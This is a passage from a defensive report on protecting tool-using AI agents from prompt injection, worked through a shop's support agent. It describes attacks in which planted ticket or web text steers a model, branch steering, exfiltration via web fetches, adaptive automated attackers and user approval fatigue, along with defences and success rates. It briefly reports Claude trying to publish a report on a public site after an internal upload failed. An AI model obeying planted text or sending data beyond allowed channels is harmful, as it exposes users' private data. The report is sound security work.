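order_no = quarantined_model("Find the order number", ticket)
order = find_order(order_no)
answer = quarantined_model("Answer the question", ticket, order)
reply_to_ticket(answer)
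```

A hostile customer wants a stranger's address and knows her order number.

1. The planning model receives the shop's task and the list of tools, and writes the five lines above. Nobody has opened the ticket yet, so nothing in it can affect the plan.
2. The interpreter runs the first line and labels the ticket as text from this customer.
3. The quarantined model reads the ticket, and the planted text steers it into returning the stranger's order number. It has no tools, so this is all the attacker can make it do. The interpreter labels the number as coming from the ticket.
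4. `find_order` returns the stranger's order. Its label permits only the stranger and the shop's staff to read it.
5. The quarantined model writes an answer that includes her address. Because the answer draws on her order, it carries the same restriction.
6. The last line would send the answer to the hostile customer. The policy compares him with the permitted readers, doesn't find him, and blocks the call.

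A genuine customer's ticket goes through the same steps, and the policy allows the reply because the recipient placed the order. The attacker controlled everything the quarantined model produced but still couldn't get the address out. For this one task, the shop gets the same protection more simply from `look_up_orders`, which never fetches the stranger's order. CaMeL is more useful when an agent has many tools and nobody can write a narrow version of each.

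### What CaMeL costs and leaves open

Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. If a policy can't settle a case, such as an e-mail to an unfamiliar address, the system can ask the user, but a user who gets too many questions starts approving everything. The CaMeL paper acknowledges both problems. Willison is enthusiastic about the design, but he is "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, since he has trouble with them himself after two decades in the field.

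Researchers disagree about how much these restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness. The CaMeL paper says that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the test with 97 everyday tasks. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) agrees that few attacks succeed against CaMeL but describes its task completion as very low. It also reports that CaMeL and another defence take three to nine times as long to run as an undefended agent. *AgenTRIM* presents a competing system, and its comparison is rough because the figures come from different papers that used different models. Lower task completion is plausible, though, because a planner that can't see the data can't react to it.

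CaMeL also doesn't stop planted text from making an answer false. If the text steers the quarantined model, a customer could read that her parcel is lost when it isn't, and no label would show the error.

A further gap appears when a plan has branches. The shop's tickets cover many subjects, so a realistic plan would have the quarantined model sort each one, with different steps to follow for a late parcel and a broken kettle. Outside text can't add a branch, but it can influence which one the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, calls this problem "branch steering". For instance, an attacker might put a fake button on a web page so that the agent follows a branch meant for another situation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to groups of agents that call one another and also finds that outside text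 can't create new steps for any of them but can determine which existing ones they take.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a test with 101 tasks and compared an ordinary agent, which decides on each step as it goes, with the version of CaMeL for computer use. Of the 74 attacks that they could run against both, 67 (90.5 per cent) succeeded against the ordinary agent and 65 (87.8 per cent) against CaMeL, so CaMeL offered almost no protection against them. The test contains only attacks designed to exploit branches, so it does not measure CaMeL's protection against planted commands.

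COBRA, a defence by the same researchers, sets limits on every branch in advance, including which values it may use and where it may send them. It reduced the attacks' success rate to zero and kept 97 per cent of the agent's usefulness on legitimate tasks. The researchers designed both the test and the defence, so others may find attacks that COBRA misses. But the idea is sound, and the shop could use it. A customer can trigger the branch that sends a replacement kettle by lying about a breakage, just as he could lie to a human employee. The program can limit the damage by allowing one replacement per order, sent only to the address on that order.

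### Checking a plan before it runs

Nikolaou and colleagues criticise CaMeL for checking tool calls one at a time, and only when they are about to happen. A company might require its incident team's approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. The agent might then spend a long time analysing an alert and discover only at the last step that its plan never asked for approval. Some rules also cover a whole series of calls. A shop might want every ticket the agent opens to end with a reply or a handover to an employee, and checking one call can't establish that.

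Their extension, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of all the paths the program could take, and a model checker (a program that tests such maps exhaustively) looks for a path that breaks a rule. The shop's rule would look like this:

**AG**(opened → **AF**(replied ∨ handed over))

**A** means "on every path", **G** "at every point" and **F** "at some later point", so the formula requires that, on every path, whenever the agent has opened a ticket, it eventually replies or hands the ticket over. If the checker finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path, and the planning model tries to repair the plan.

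Other rules concern where values come from. CaMeLoT ranks sources by trust, from highest to lowest: fixed text in the plan, the user's request, outside text, and anything a quarantined model produced. A value made from several others gets the lowest trust level among them. In one of the paper's examples, a plan reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's address there, and sends him a message. A rule that recipients must be trusted rejects this plan before the agent has read anything.

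Checking a plan before it runs saves time and money and avoids having to undo a half-finished plan. But CaMeLoT is deliberately conservative about loops, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. It also can't settle rules that depend on actual values, such as whether a particular customer may read a particular order, so CaMeL still has to check those as the plan runs.

### Granting tools one step at a time

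AgenTRIM, a system by Betser and colleagues, changes which tools an agent can use at each step without changing how the agent plans. Before deployment, it lists the agent's tools by analysing the code and running the agent. It then labels each tool, by default marking read-only tools as low-risk and tools that change something as high-risk.

When the agent proposes only low-risk tool calls, it keeps access to all its low-risk tools. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just the tools it proposed. If it proposes both, the high-risk calls wait for a later step. A second language model then judges each high-risk call and is given only a short summary of the task and the progress so far, without the agent's reasoning.

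The researchers tested AgenTRIM on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with four simpler defences. These are averages over five runs, with one standard style of attack:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 71.1% | 60.4% |
| Marking tool results as data | 15.4% | 69.8% | 61.2% |
| Repeating the user's request | 11.9% | 78.5% | 70.5% |
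| An injection detector | 5.0% | 40.6% | 26.8% |
| Choosing the tools at the start | 4.6% | 62.8% | 56.9% |
| AgenTRIM | 2.3% | 77.1% | 69.2% |

The detector and the early tool selection stopped about the same share of attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks with the detector. Early tool selection is a simple form of least privilege in which a model picks the tools the task needs and the program disables the rest. AgenTRIM stopped more attacks and completed more tasks than the undefended agent, perhaps because it tracks progress and stops the agent from calling the same tool repeatedly. It took about 1.85 times as long and cost about twice as much to run.

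Most of the attacks that still worked asked the agent to visit a particular website. These succeeded in about half of the 21 tasks that contained them. AgenTRIM treated visiting a page as a low-risk, read-only action, but opening an address can also send data out, as the leak through Claude's `web_fetch` showed. An organisation that adopts AgenTRIM should therefore reconsider the default labels. Labelling everything as high-risk wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent completed many fewer tasks when this was tested.

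The low attack rate also depends on the second model, since more attacks succeeded when the researchers removed it. That model reads a summary that draws on tool results, so outside text can probably influence the model indirectly. AgenTRIM therefore combines a limit in code with a model's judgement. The 2.3 per cent figure measures how often particular attacks worked on an old model, and a determined attacker might succeed more often.

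*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates least privilege into several levels, including which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, which values the agent may put in a call and how much data comes back. AgenTRIM's filter, which grants tools step by step, covers only the first two. If a task legitimately involves a payment, the payment tool has to be available, and only the second model can stop a steered agent from paying the wrong recipient. `look_up_orders` limits both the call values and the returned data, because the program fixes the customer number and the query returns four columns.

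### Closing the ways out

An organisation can also accept that planted text will sometimes steer the agent and concentrate on stopping data from leaving. Willison (2026) considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove without making an agent much less useful.

OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for business and institutional customers in February and extended it to personal accounts on 4 June. With the setting on, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also prevents ChatGPT from showing images from the web or downloading files, blocks network access for code it writes in its Canvas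 editor, and turns off the agent mode and the research tool.

These limits don't depend on a model recognising an attack, but they reduce what the product can do. Search results may be out of date or missing, and anyone who wants ChatGPT to book or buy something has to turn the setting off. OpenAI therefore recommends the setting only for people and organisations with sensitive data. Willison welcomes it but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's normal settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

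Even with Lockdown Mode on, planted text in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make an answer wrong. Memory and file uploads work as before, so ChatGPT may still hold a lot of private data. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A personal user who needs a blocked feature can switch the setting off for a single chat, but that leaves the chat without its protection.

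Connected apps are the largest remaining gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when either conflicts with its protections. In workspaces that an organisation manages, it doesn't turn apps off automatically because some work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow.

OpenAI's advice to those administrators is useful well beyond ChatGPT. OpenAI rates reading through a trusted app as less likely to send data out, though the app can still supply the data an attacker wants. It advises against writing anything through a trusted app unless the administrator can confirm that no attacker will see the result. For example, a company may trust its project tracker completely, but if outside contractors can read the comments, a steered agent can leak data by posting one.

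A list of trusted destinations often doesn't account for who can read the data sent there. In the Claude Cowork leak, the data went to Anthropic's own address, and in the Supabase demonstration, tokens only moved within the developer's own database, but the attacker could read the data in both places. A limit on outbound channels therefore has to control who can read what the agent writes, which is harder to determine than a web address and can change when someone shares a folder.

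### Approval by a person or a classifier

Many agents ask a person to approve risky actions, so that the final decision doesn't rest with a model that planted text can steer. This safeguard depends on the person reading each request carefully, and there is little good evidence that people do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that reviews each action in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

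Anthropic also reports how the two overlapped. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. This makes it possible to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have stopped only six more dangerous commands, raising the total from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The other 110 got past both.

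Fatigue seems to be part of the reason people approve dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of them early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. In normal use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks turned off.

Anthropic had an interest in this result. It published the experiment to announce that the classifier would become the default for most subscribers, and the same article promotes longer unattended sessions and higher output. The testers were working on someone else's project, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own files are at stake. On the other hand, they knew that they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. To close the gap between 13.6 and 89 per cent, people would have to be several times more careful at their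 own desks. Willison, who has no stake in the product, accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have missed 11 per cent.

The classifier is a model, so its decision can depend on how an attack looks, unlike the result of comparing customer numbers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it for weaknesses with artificial attacks. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the classifier, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Researchers have since found further failures, including an attack from August 2026 that its discoverer says works about 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic says the classifier doesn't eliminate risk and still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

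User review may work better when requests are rare and easy to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. They probably reject many plans because they want something different, not because they see a danger, but the higher rate suggests that they read the plans. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that users of a file-management assistant would have to confirm many commands that only a computer expert could understand.

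The shop could require an employee's approval for uncommon actions, such as redirecting a parcel, but shouldn't require it for each of 400 replies a day. The approval request should show the customer's name, the old address and the new one, taken from the shop's records and the proposed tool call. It shouldn't include the model's own explanation of why the change is reasonable, because an attacker steering the agent could use that explanation to mislead the employee.

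### Comparing the measures

The guarantees below hold only if the code is correct and nobody has turned the measure off.

| Measure | What it guarantees | What it only makes less likely | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping to the sender's privileges | A steered agent can't reach what the sender may not have | False or embarrassing replies | People have to handle requests that need wider access |
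| CaMeL | Outside text can't add steps, and data can't go where a policy forbids | The wrong branch, or false content in a permitted message | Policies to write and maintain, slower runs and less flexibility |
| AgenTRIM | High-risk tools are unavailable in low-risk steps | Harmful changes that the agent proposes and the second model approves | About 1.85 times the running time and twice the cost |
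| Lockdown Mode | Browsing sends no live requests to outside sites | Theft through connected apps | Old search results and no agent mode |
| Approval by a person | The action waits for an answer | Harmful actions, if the person reads the request | Attention, which runs out |
| Automatic classifier | Nothing about any particular action | Harmful actions, including many that people would approve | Some extra computing and some blocked legitimate actions |

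Choosing between these measures would be easier if researchers reported the same things about each. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says the field has no agreed way to evaluate least privilege. An evaluation that counted only the attacks stopped would give a perfect score to a system that refuses everything. The paper proposes that evaluations also report how many legitimate actions a system wrongly refuses, the burden on users and the delay.

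The shop can get most of its protection from the first row, because each session serves one customer and needs only that customer's data. It has little reason to build CaMeL for that job. A company whose assistant reads strangers' e-mail and acts with an employee's full access has a much stronger reason to build it, and would also need limits on each branch of the assistant's plans.

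## Estimating the remaining risk and deciding whether to deploy

Once the shop has put its limits in place, it has to decide whether to let the agent answer real customers. That depends on how often attackers manage to steer the agent and how much harm it can do when they succeed. The shop can measure the possible harm on its own, and the result is the same whichever model it uses. The attackers' success rate is much harder to measure because it varies with the model, the setting and the attacker's patience.

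### Testing what a steered agent can do

A reviewer can test David C's worst case, an attacker with direct access to the tools, by taking the model out and choosing the tool calls themselves, much as Meng and colleagues replaced a browser agent with hostile scripts. In the shop, the test might go like this:

1. A programmer sets up a copy of the system with the same program, tools and limits, but with invented customers and test accounts.
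2. The reviewer plants dummy secrets wherever an attacker might look. Each contains its own marker, such as a street name that exists nowhere else, so anyone who finds a leaked secret can tell where it came from.
3. The reviewer sends in a ticket as one of the invented customers. The program starts a session as usual, but the reviewer makes the tool calls in place of the model, with any values they like.
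4. Afterwards, the reviewer looks for the markers everywhere an outsider could read them, including the reply, the courier's site and the log of a test server that stands in for the attacker's. They also check whether any records have changed.

The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, which tests how coding agents respond to planted text, uses dummy secrets in a similar way. It puts marked values in a file and in environment variables, inside a sandbox with no network connection. The test includes the model because it measures the model's behaviour.

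For the shop's limited agent, the reviewer would try at least these calls:

| What the reviewer tries | Where the marker is | Result if the limits hold |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch someone else's ticket | In another customer's ticket | The program refuses |
| Search for the payroll | In a file outside the 200 | The search finds nothing |
| Look up another customer's orders | In that customer's address | The tool returns only the sender's own orders |
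| View or redirect another parcel | In the recipient's name | The request doesn't reach the courier |
| Open a page on the test server | In the web address | The server's log stays empty |
| Answer a different ticket | In the reply | The reply goes to the sender of the current ticket |
| Send a link to an outside page | In the link | The program removes the link |

The calls have to go through the program that enforces the limits, since a direct connection to the database would bypass them. It helps if the reviewer is someone other than the programmer who wrote the limits, because that programmer would probably try only the cases they had already thought of. The shop should then put the model back and run it on a few hundred old tickets, because an agent that refuses everything would also pass the reviewer's test.

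Even if every limit holds, the reviewer can still write anything to the person who sent the ticket, including a false promise of a refund or the contents of any of the 200 files. A driver's note on the courier's page could also lead the agent to give an honest customer a wrong answer. The shop has to accept these possible harms if it deploys the agent. There may be others, since the test covers only what the reviewer thought to try.

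### A test with no successful attacks

The best recent result for a model's resistance comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned to test coding agents in July 2026. It used 72 scenarios with text planted to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking sensitive data or committing fraud, and ran each scenario ten times against each model. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions.

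Nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. With the permission checks turned off, only about 2 of 2,160 attempts against the three models combined succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed the planted text in 137 of 720 attempts when it had full access, and in 42 when a second model reviewed its actions.

Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic commented that the company should have announced this as the defeat of the lethal trifecta. Willison would love to believe it but wants more independent confirmation. Johann Rehberger's August attack on auto mode didn't depend on the model following planted instructions, so a test of prompt injection could easily have missed it.

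Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than against the models being tested. This made the comparison between the tested models fairer, but a real attacker would tailor the attack to the target model.

### Six thousand e-mails to one assistant

Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an e-mail address and a file of secrets, and invited the public to try to make it leak them. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short set of rules not to follow instructions in e-mails. Willison (2026) reports that nobody had succeeded after 6,000 attempts.

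This is encouraging, but most of the first 4,000 e-mails, from 1,600 senders, were one-off attempts, according to *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026). Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 messages with the assistant would be more dangerous. After about 500 e-mails, the assistant also wrote in its memory that this was probably a security exercise, and it began skipping messages that looked like attacks. Later senders therefore faced an assistant that was already suspicious, which a real attacker might not.

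The assistant also had an easier job than the shop's agent. It never had a good reason to send anyone the secrets, so refusing was always right. The shop's agent has to tell customers where their parcels are going, but it would leak private data if it gave one customer's address to another.

Opus 4.6 was much more vulnerable to attack when it operated a computer through its screen than in a coding test, where no attack succeeded. According to VentureBeat, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model used the screen. By the 200th attempt, the success rate rose to 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards.

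### Results for newer models

Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model. Recent cards from Anthropic and OpenAI include results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks it collected in public competitions. The benchmark covers coding, ordinary tool calls and computer use through a screen. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September.

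| Model | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The comparison is slightly rough because Anthropic's figures come from 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's from 1,810. Gray Swan also tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, but GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. Neither card covers Gemini 4 Argon, whose own card is dated 13 October 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

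The risk also depends on the setting. Within 15 attempts, attackers had a 4.1 per cent chance of success against Fable 5.1 when it operated a computer through its screen, 0.3 per cent when it was coding and 0.0 per cent when it made ordinary tool calls. Four of the shop's five tools are ordinary calls, the setting with the lowest rate. The shop would have reason to replace `control_browser` with a simple parcel look-up if the courier ever offers one.

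A more capable model isn't necessarily more resistant to attacks. In browser tests that Anthropic published in July, with the safeguards off, attacks succeeded in 29.7 per cent of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent against the less capable Sonnet 5. In auto mode, no attacks succeeded against either model.

In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injections that got through also fell sharply, from 3.77 per cent for the earlier model to 0.21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. However, the test attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. Astra may therefore resist these attacks better than it would resist attackers who use different methods.

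These scores also go out of date quickly. In July, an attacker had a 2.0 per cent chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September this had risen to 4.8 per cent, after Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

The most serious challenge to such results is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by a user to get forbidden answers from a model). Most of the defences were originally reported to let almost no attacks through, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

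They did it with essentially known kinds of attack. An automated attacker repeatedly submits text to the defended model, scores the result and revises the text. In one version, a language model learned from the scores to write better attacks. In another, a program kept the most successful texts and used a model to generate variations on them. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

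Two of the broken defences, marking some of the text and repeating the user's request, did fairly well in the earlier comparison with AgenTRIM. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both defences. Human attackers found 265 ways past the marking and 178 past the repeated request.

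The study tested whether the defences could be broken, however much effort it took. Its attackers had a lot of computing power and in some cases access to the model's internals, which a hostile customer of the shop is unlikely to have. The results are also from 2025, and newer models are much harder to steer.

Adaptive attacks still work in 2026, though. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker called Shade on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as its targets, and then ran it 200 times per scenario against newer ones. Anthropic reports these results for the newer models with extended reasoning:

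| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |

With a detector that scans tool results for planted instructions, Fable 5.1's figures fell to 2.05 per cent of attempts and 18 scenarios.

Anthropic runs a classifier that screens for dangerous hacking requests and passes suspicious ones to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answered 95 per cent of the requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded, so it wasn't really the weak point. But a customer who chose Fable 5.1 for such work would get the same mixture of models, so the worse figure is the relevant one.

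Anthropic considers this test deliberately generous to attackers, who normally can't practise on the exact system they want to attack and who risk discovery with each attempt. These limits only partly apply to a hostile customer of the shop, who doesn't know the agent's instructions or tools but can send tickets and study the replies.

### What no successes in 720 attempts can prove

An attack with a small chance of success may still fail 720 times in a row by luck. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all 720 fail is (1 − p)^720. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.42 per cent, so 0.42 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest success rate still reasonably compatible with 720 failures. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound whenever a large number of attempts all fail.

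3 / 720 = 0.42%

The ten attempts at each scenario probably weren't independent, since they used the same task and presumably much the same planted text. In the extreme case, all ten would always have the same result, and the test would contain only 72 separate pieces of evidence:

3 / 72 = 4.2%

The Shade results suggest that an attack's chance of success depends heavily on the scenario. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had had the same 9.26 per cent chance of success, a scenario would have survived 200 attempts only about four times in a billion, yet nine of the 40 scenarios did. Attacks evidently succeeded repeatedly in some of the others.

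The 4.2 per cent figure is more useful here because the shop's support desk is a single situation that attackers can try repeatedly. The figure is roughly the chance that the shop is one of the situations where such attacks work. Testing the same 72 scenarios on more models, or running each another hundred times, wouldn't reduce the figure much. The shop would learn more from a few dozen new scenarios based on its own tickets.

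### From a success rate to a yearly risk

The agent reads 400 tickets a day, or 146,000 a year. The shop doesn't know how many are attacks, so the table uses two guesses. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of attacks multiplied by the success rate.

| Share of tickets that are attacks | Attacks a year | Successes a year at 0.42% | Successes a year at 4.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 14.6 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
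| 1 in 100 | 1,460 | 6 | 61 |

The result ranges from one success in about 16 years to more than one a week. Most of this spread comes from the share of tickets that are attacks, which the shop can estimate by reading tickets. If an employee reads 300 random tickets and finds no attack, the same shortcut puts the share at no more than 3 / 300, or 1 in 100. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, someone would have to read 30,000 tickets, or 75 days' worth, without finding an attack. They would also need to read the raw text, because an attacker can hide instructions from view.

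An average rate says little about one determined attacker. If he makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.42 per cent chance, he succeeds at least once with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.0042)^1000 = 98.5%

If the attacker sent all 1,000 tickets at once, they would equal two and a half days of the shop's normal mail, and someone would surely notice. Sending three a day would take him about eleven months but might attract no attention.

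These figures are upper bounds, not forecasts. The true success rate in the Trajectory Labs test could be far below 0.42 per cent, or even zero. But the bounds apply only to conditions like those in the test, which used attacks aimed at an older model on coding agents with browser tools. An attacker who tailors his text to the shop's agent could do better than any figure in the table. The attempts also wouldn't be independent. An attacker whose first ticket works can send it again the next day, and if the first 100 fail, the agent may keep resisting in that situation.

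The successful attacks would therefore probably cluster. At an average rate of 0.6 a year, the shop might have no incidents for years and then dozens in a week, after somebody finds a text that works, rather than one every 20 months.

### The shop's agent before and after

The shop has far more control over how much harm each successful attack does than over how many attackers there are or how well the model resists them. It can do little about the number of attackers, and it depends on the model's developer for most of the resistance.

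| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets in one session | Up to 400 | 1 |
| Files within reach | 40,000 | 200, all fit for publication |
| Database access | Any command on 30 tables | One fixed query |
| Customers whose orders it can see | 50,000 | 1, the ticket's sender |
| Websites with an open login | 5 | 1, limited to viewing the current parcel |
| Who can receive a reply | The sender of any ticket | The sender of the current ticket |
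| Known routes from a ticket to serious harm | 11 | 0 |
| Worst known result of one successful attack | Theft or loss of all customer records | A false or embarrassing reply |

At 0.06 successful attacks a year, the most optimistic figure in the earlier table, the original agent would have had about a 6 per cent chance each year of losing every customer's data. With the limits, even 61 successful attacks a year would mean 61 bad replies, nearly all sent to the attackers. Some could still cost the shop money, for example if a customer held it to a refund that the agent promised. The program should therefore attach a standard line saying that only an employee can approve refunds.

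The zero in the table covers only the routes the reviewer listed. A bug in the code that supplies the customer number could reopen several of them at once.

Hostile tickets can cost money and disrupt service even when they fail. Irarrázaval's challenge used about $500 of model usage, or roughly 8 cents per e-mail, and Google suspended his account because of the traffic. The shop can limit how many tickets each customer opens per day. Every ticket gets a new session, so a wave of attacks can't make the agent so cautious that it starts ignoring honest customers, as Irarrázaval's agent did.

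### When to refuse deployment

David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. Willison was impressed by the 6,000 failed e-mails, but he still wouldn't recommend a production system in which prompt injection could do irreversible damage. Likewise, the shop shouldn't deploy the agent if it couldn't tolerate the result of an attack that works every time until an employee notices.

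The original agent clearly fails, because nobody can take back 50,000 customers' details once a thief has copied them. The limited agent passes. More generally, an organisation should refuse deployment in any of these cases:

- The worst-case test leads to harm that the organisation couldn't undo or afford.
- The only thing preventing such harm is an instruction to the model, a classifier or a person who approves hundreds of requests a day.
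- Nobody can say which accounts and logins the agent uses.
- Nobody could find out afterwards what the agent did, or stop it within minutes.

A deployer can reject one tool and still deploy the rest of the agent. If the courier has no view-only login and the shop can't write rules for the site's requests, malicious input could still steer the agent into redirecting parcels. The shop could then leave out `control_browser`, have employees handle failed deliveries and let the agent answer everything else.

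One objection is that this standard doesn't account for how good the models have become. Companies hire people who could, in the worst case, steal all the money in the till, and they rely on most people being honest. The standard would also rule out many popular agents, including any coding agent that can read private code, open web pages and send data anywhere.

But a company's employees don't all fall for the same trick on the same day. As Anthropic points out, an attacker can send one e-mail to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. An organisation that relies on the model alone may fail at the same time as everyone else who uses that model, even if it did nothing to attract an attacker.

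Agents also cause harm that no outsider planned. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and told it when to ask the user for confirmation. The agent still caused unintended harm in 3.0 per cent of cases. The tasks were designed with traps, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower. A limit enforced in code would contain such mistakes as well as attacks.

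The objection is more convincing where the damage is small or easy to reverse. Suppose an agent sorts a company's internal documents, rarely reads anything from outside and works on files that are backed up daily. A successful attack might lose the company a morning's work, and that risk is reasonable if the model resists nearly every attempt. A better model can justify accepting more of this kind of harm, but it doesn't justify giving an agent that reads strangers' messages the power to take irreversible actions.

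### What to log

David C recommends working out in advance what normal activity looks like and logging enough to spot anything else, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. For each ticket, the shop should record:

- the ticket number and customer number that the program fixed at the start
- the full text that the model read, including tool results
- every tool call with its values, and whether the program allowed it
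- the reply that went out
- the name and version of the model that answered, which may not be the one the shop asked for.

Refused calls deserve the closest attention, although many will have causes other than an attack. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code's auto mode, include at least one blocked action. At Anthropic, when a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, with no attacker involved. The shop might therefore raise an alarm only when the same customer's tickets lead to several refused calls.

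The shop can also reuse the dummy secrets from the worst-case test by keeping a few invented customers in its live database, each with a marked address. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send these addresses, so if one appears in a reply, the program should hold the message and stop the agent. This would catch some leaks that nobody had foreseen, but it would miss a thief who took only one real customer's data.

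The logs will contain 146,000 customers' messages a year, so they will be a new store of private data that also needs protection. The shop should keep the logs where the agent can neither read nor change them, and delete them after a fixed period.

### Which changes need a new review

The decision to deploy applies to one combination of tools, data and people. An employee who later adds a tool may create a new way for the agent to cause harm without changing the existing limits.

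| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new parameter on an old one | The list of routes and the worst-case test |
| A new login, or wider permissions on an existing account | The list of routes and the worst-case test |
| A new source of data, such as customers' attachments | The list of routes and the worst-case test |
| New readers, for example if the courier starts showing delivery notes to recipients | The search for outbound channels |
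| A new model, or a change in how the provider runs it | The run on old tickets and the estimate of how often attacks succeed |

Changing the model doesn't affect the worst-case test, because a person or a script makes the calls. But it can greatly affect the attack success rate, even if the model's name stays the same. In July, Anthropic reported that Shade's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts and 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, it reported 2.68 per cent and 27 scenarios for the same model. The later test included the classifier that passes some requests to Opus 4.8, and the older model answered 57 per cent of the requests. A customer who had accepted a risk based on the July figures would have had reason to reassess it.

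The shop can speed up repeat reviews by saving the reviewer's tool calls as scripts. A programmer can then rerun them in a few minutes after every update and write new ones only for new tools. The scripts should also run once a month even when the shop has changed nothing, because the courier can redesign its website without telling anyone.
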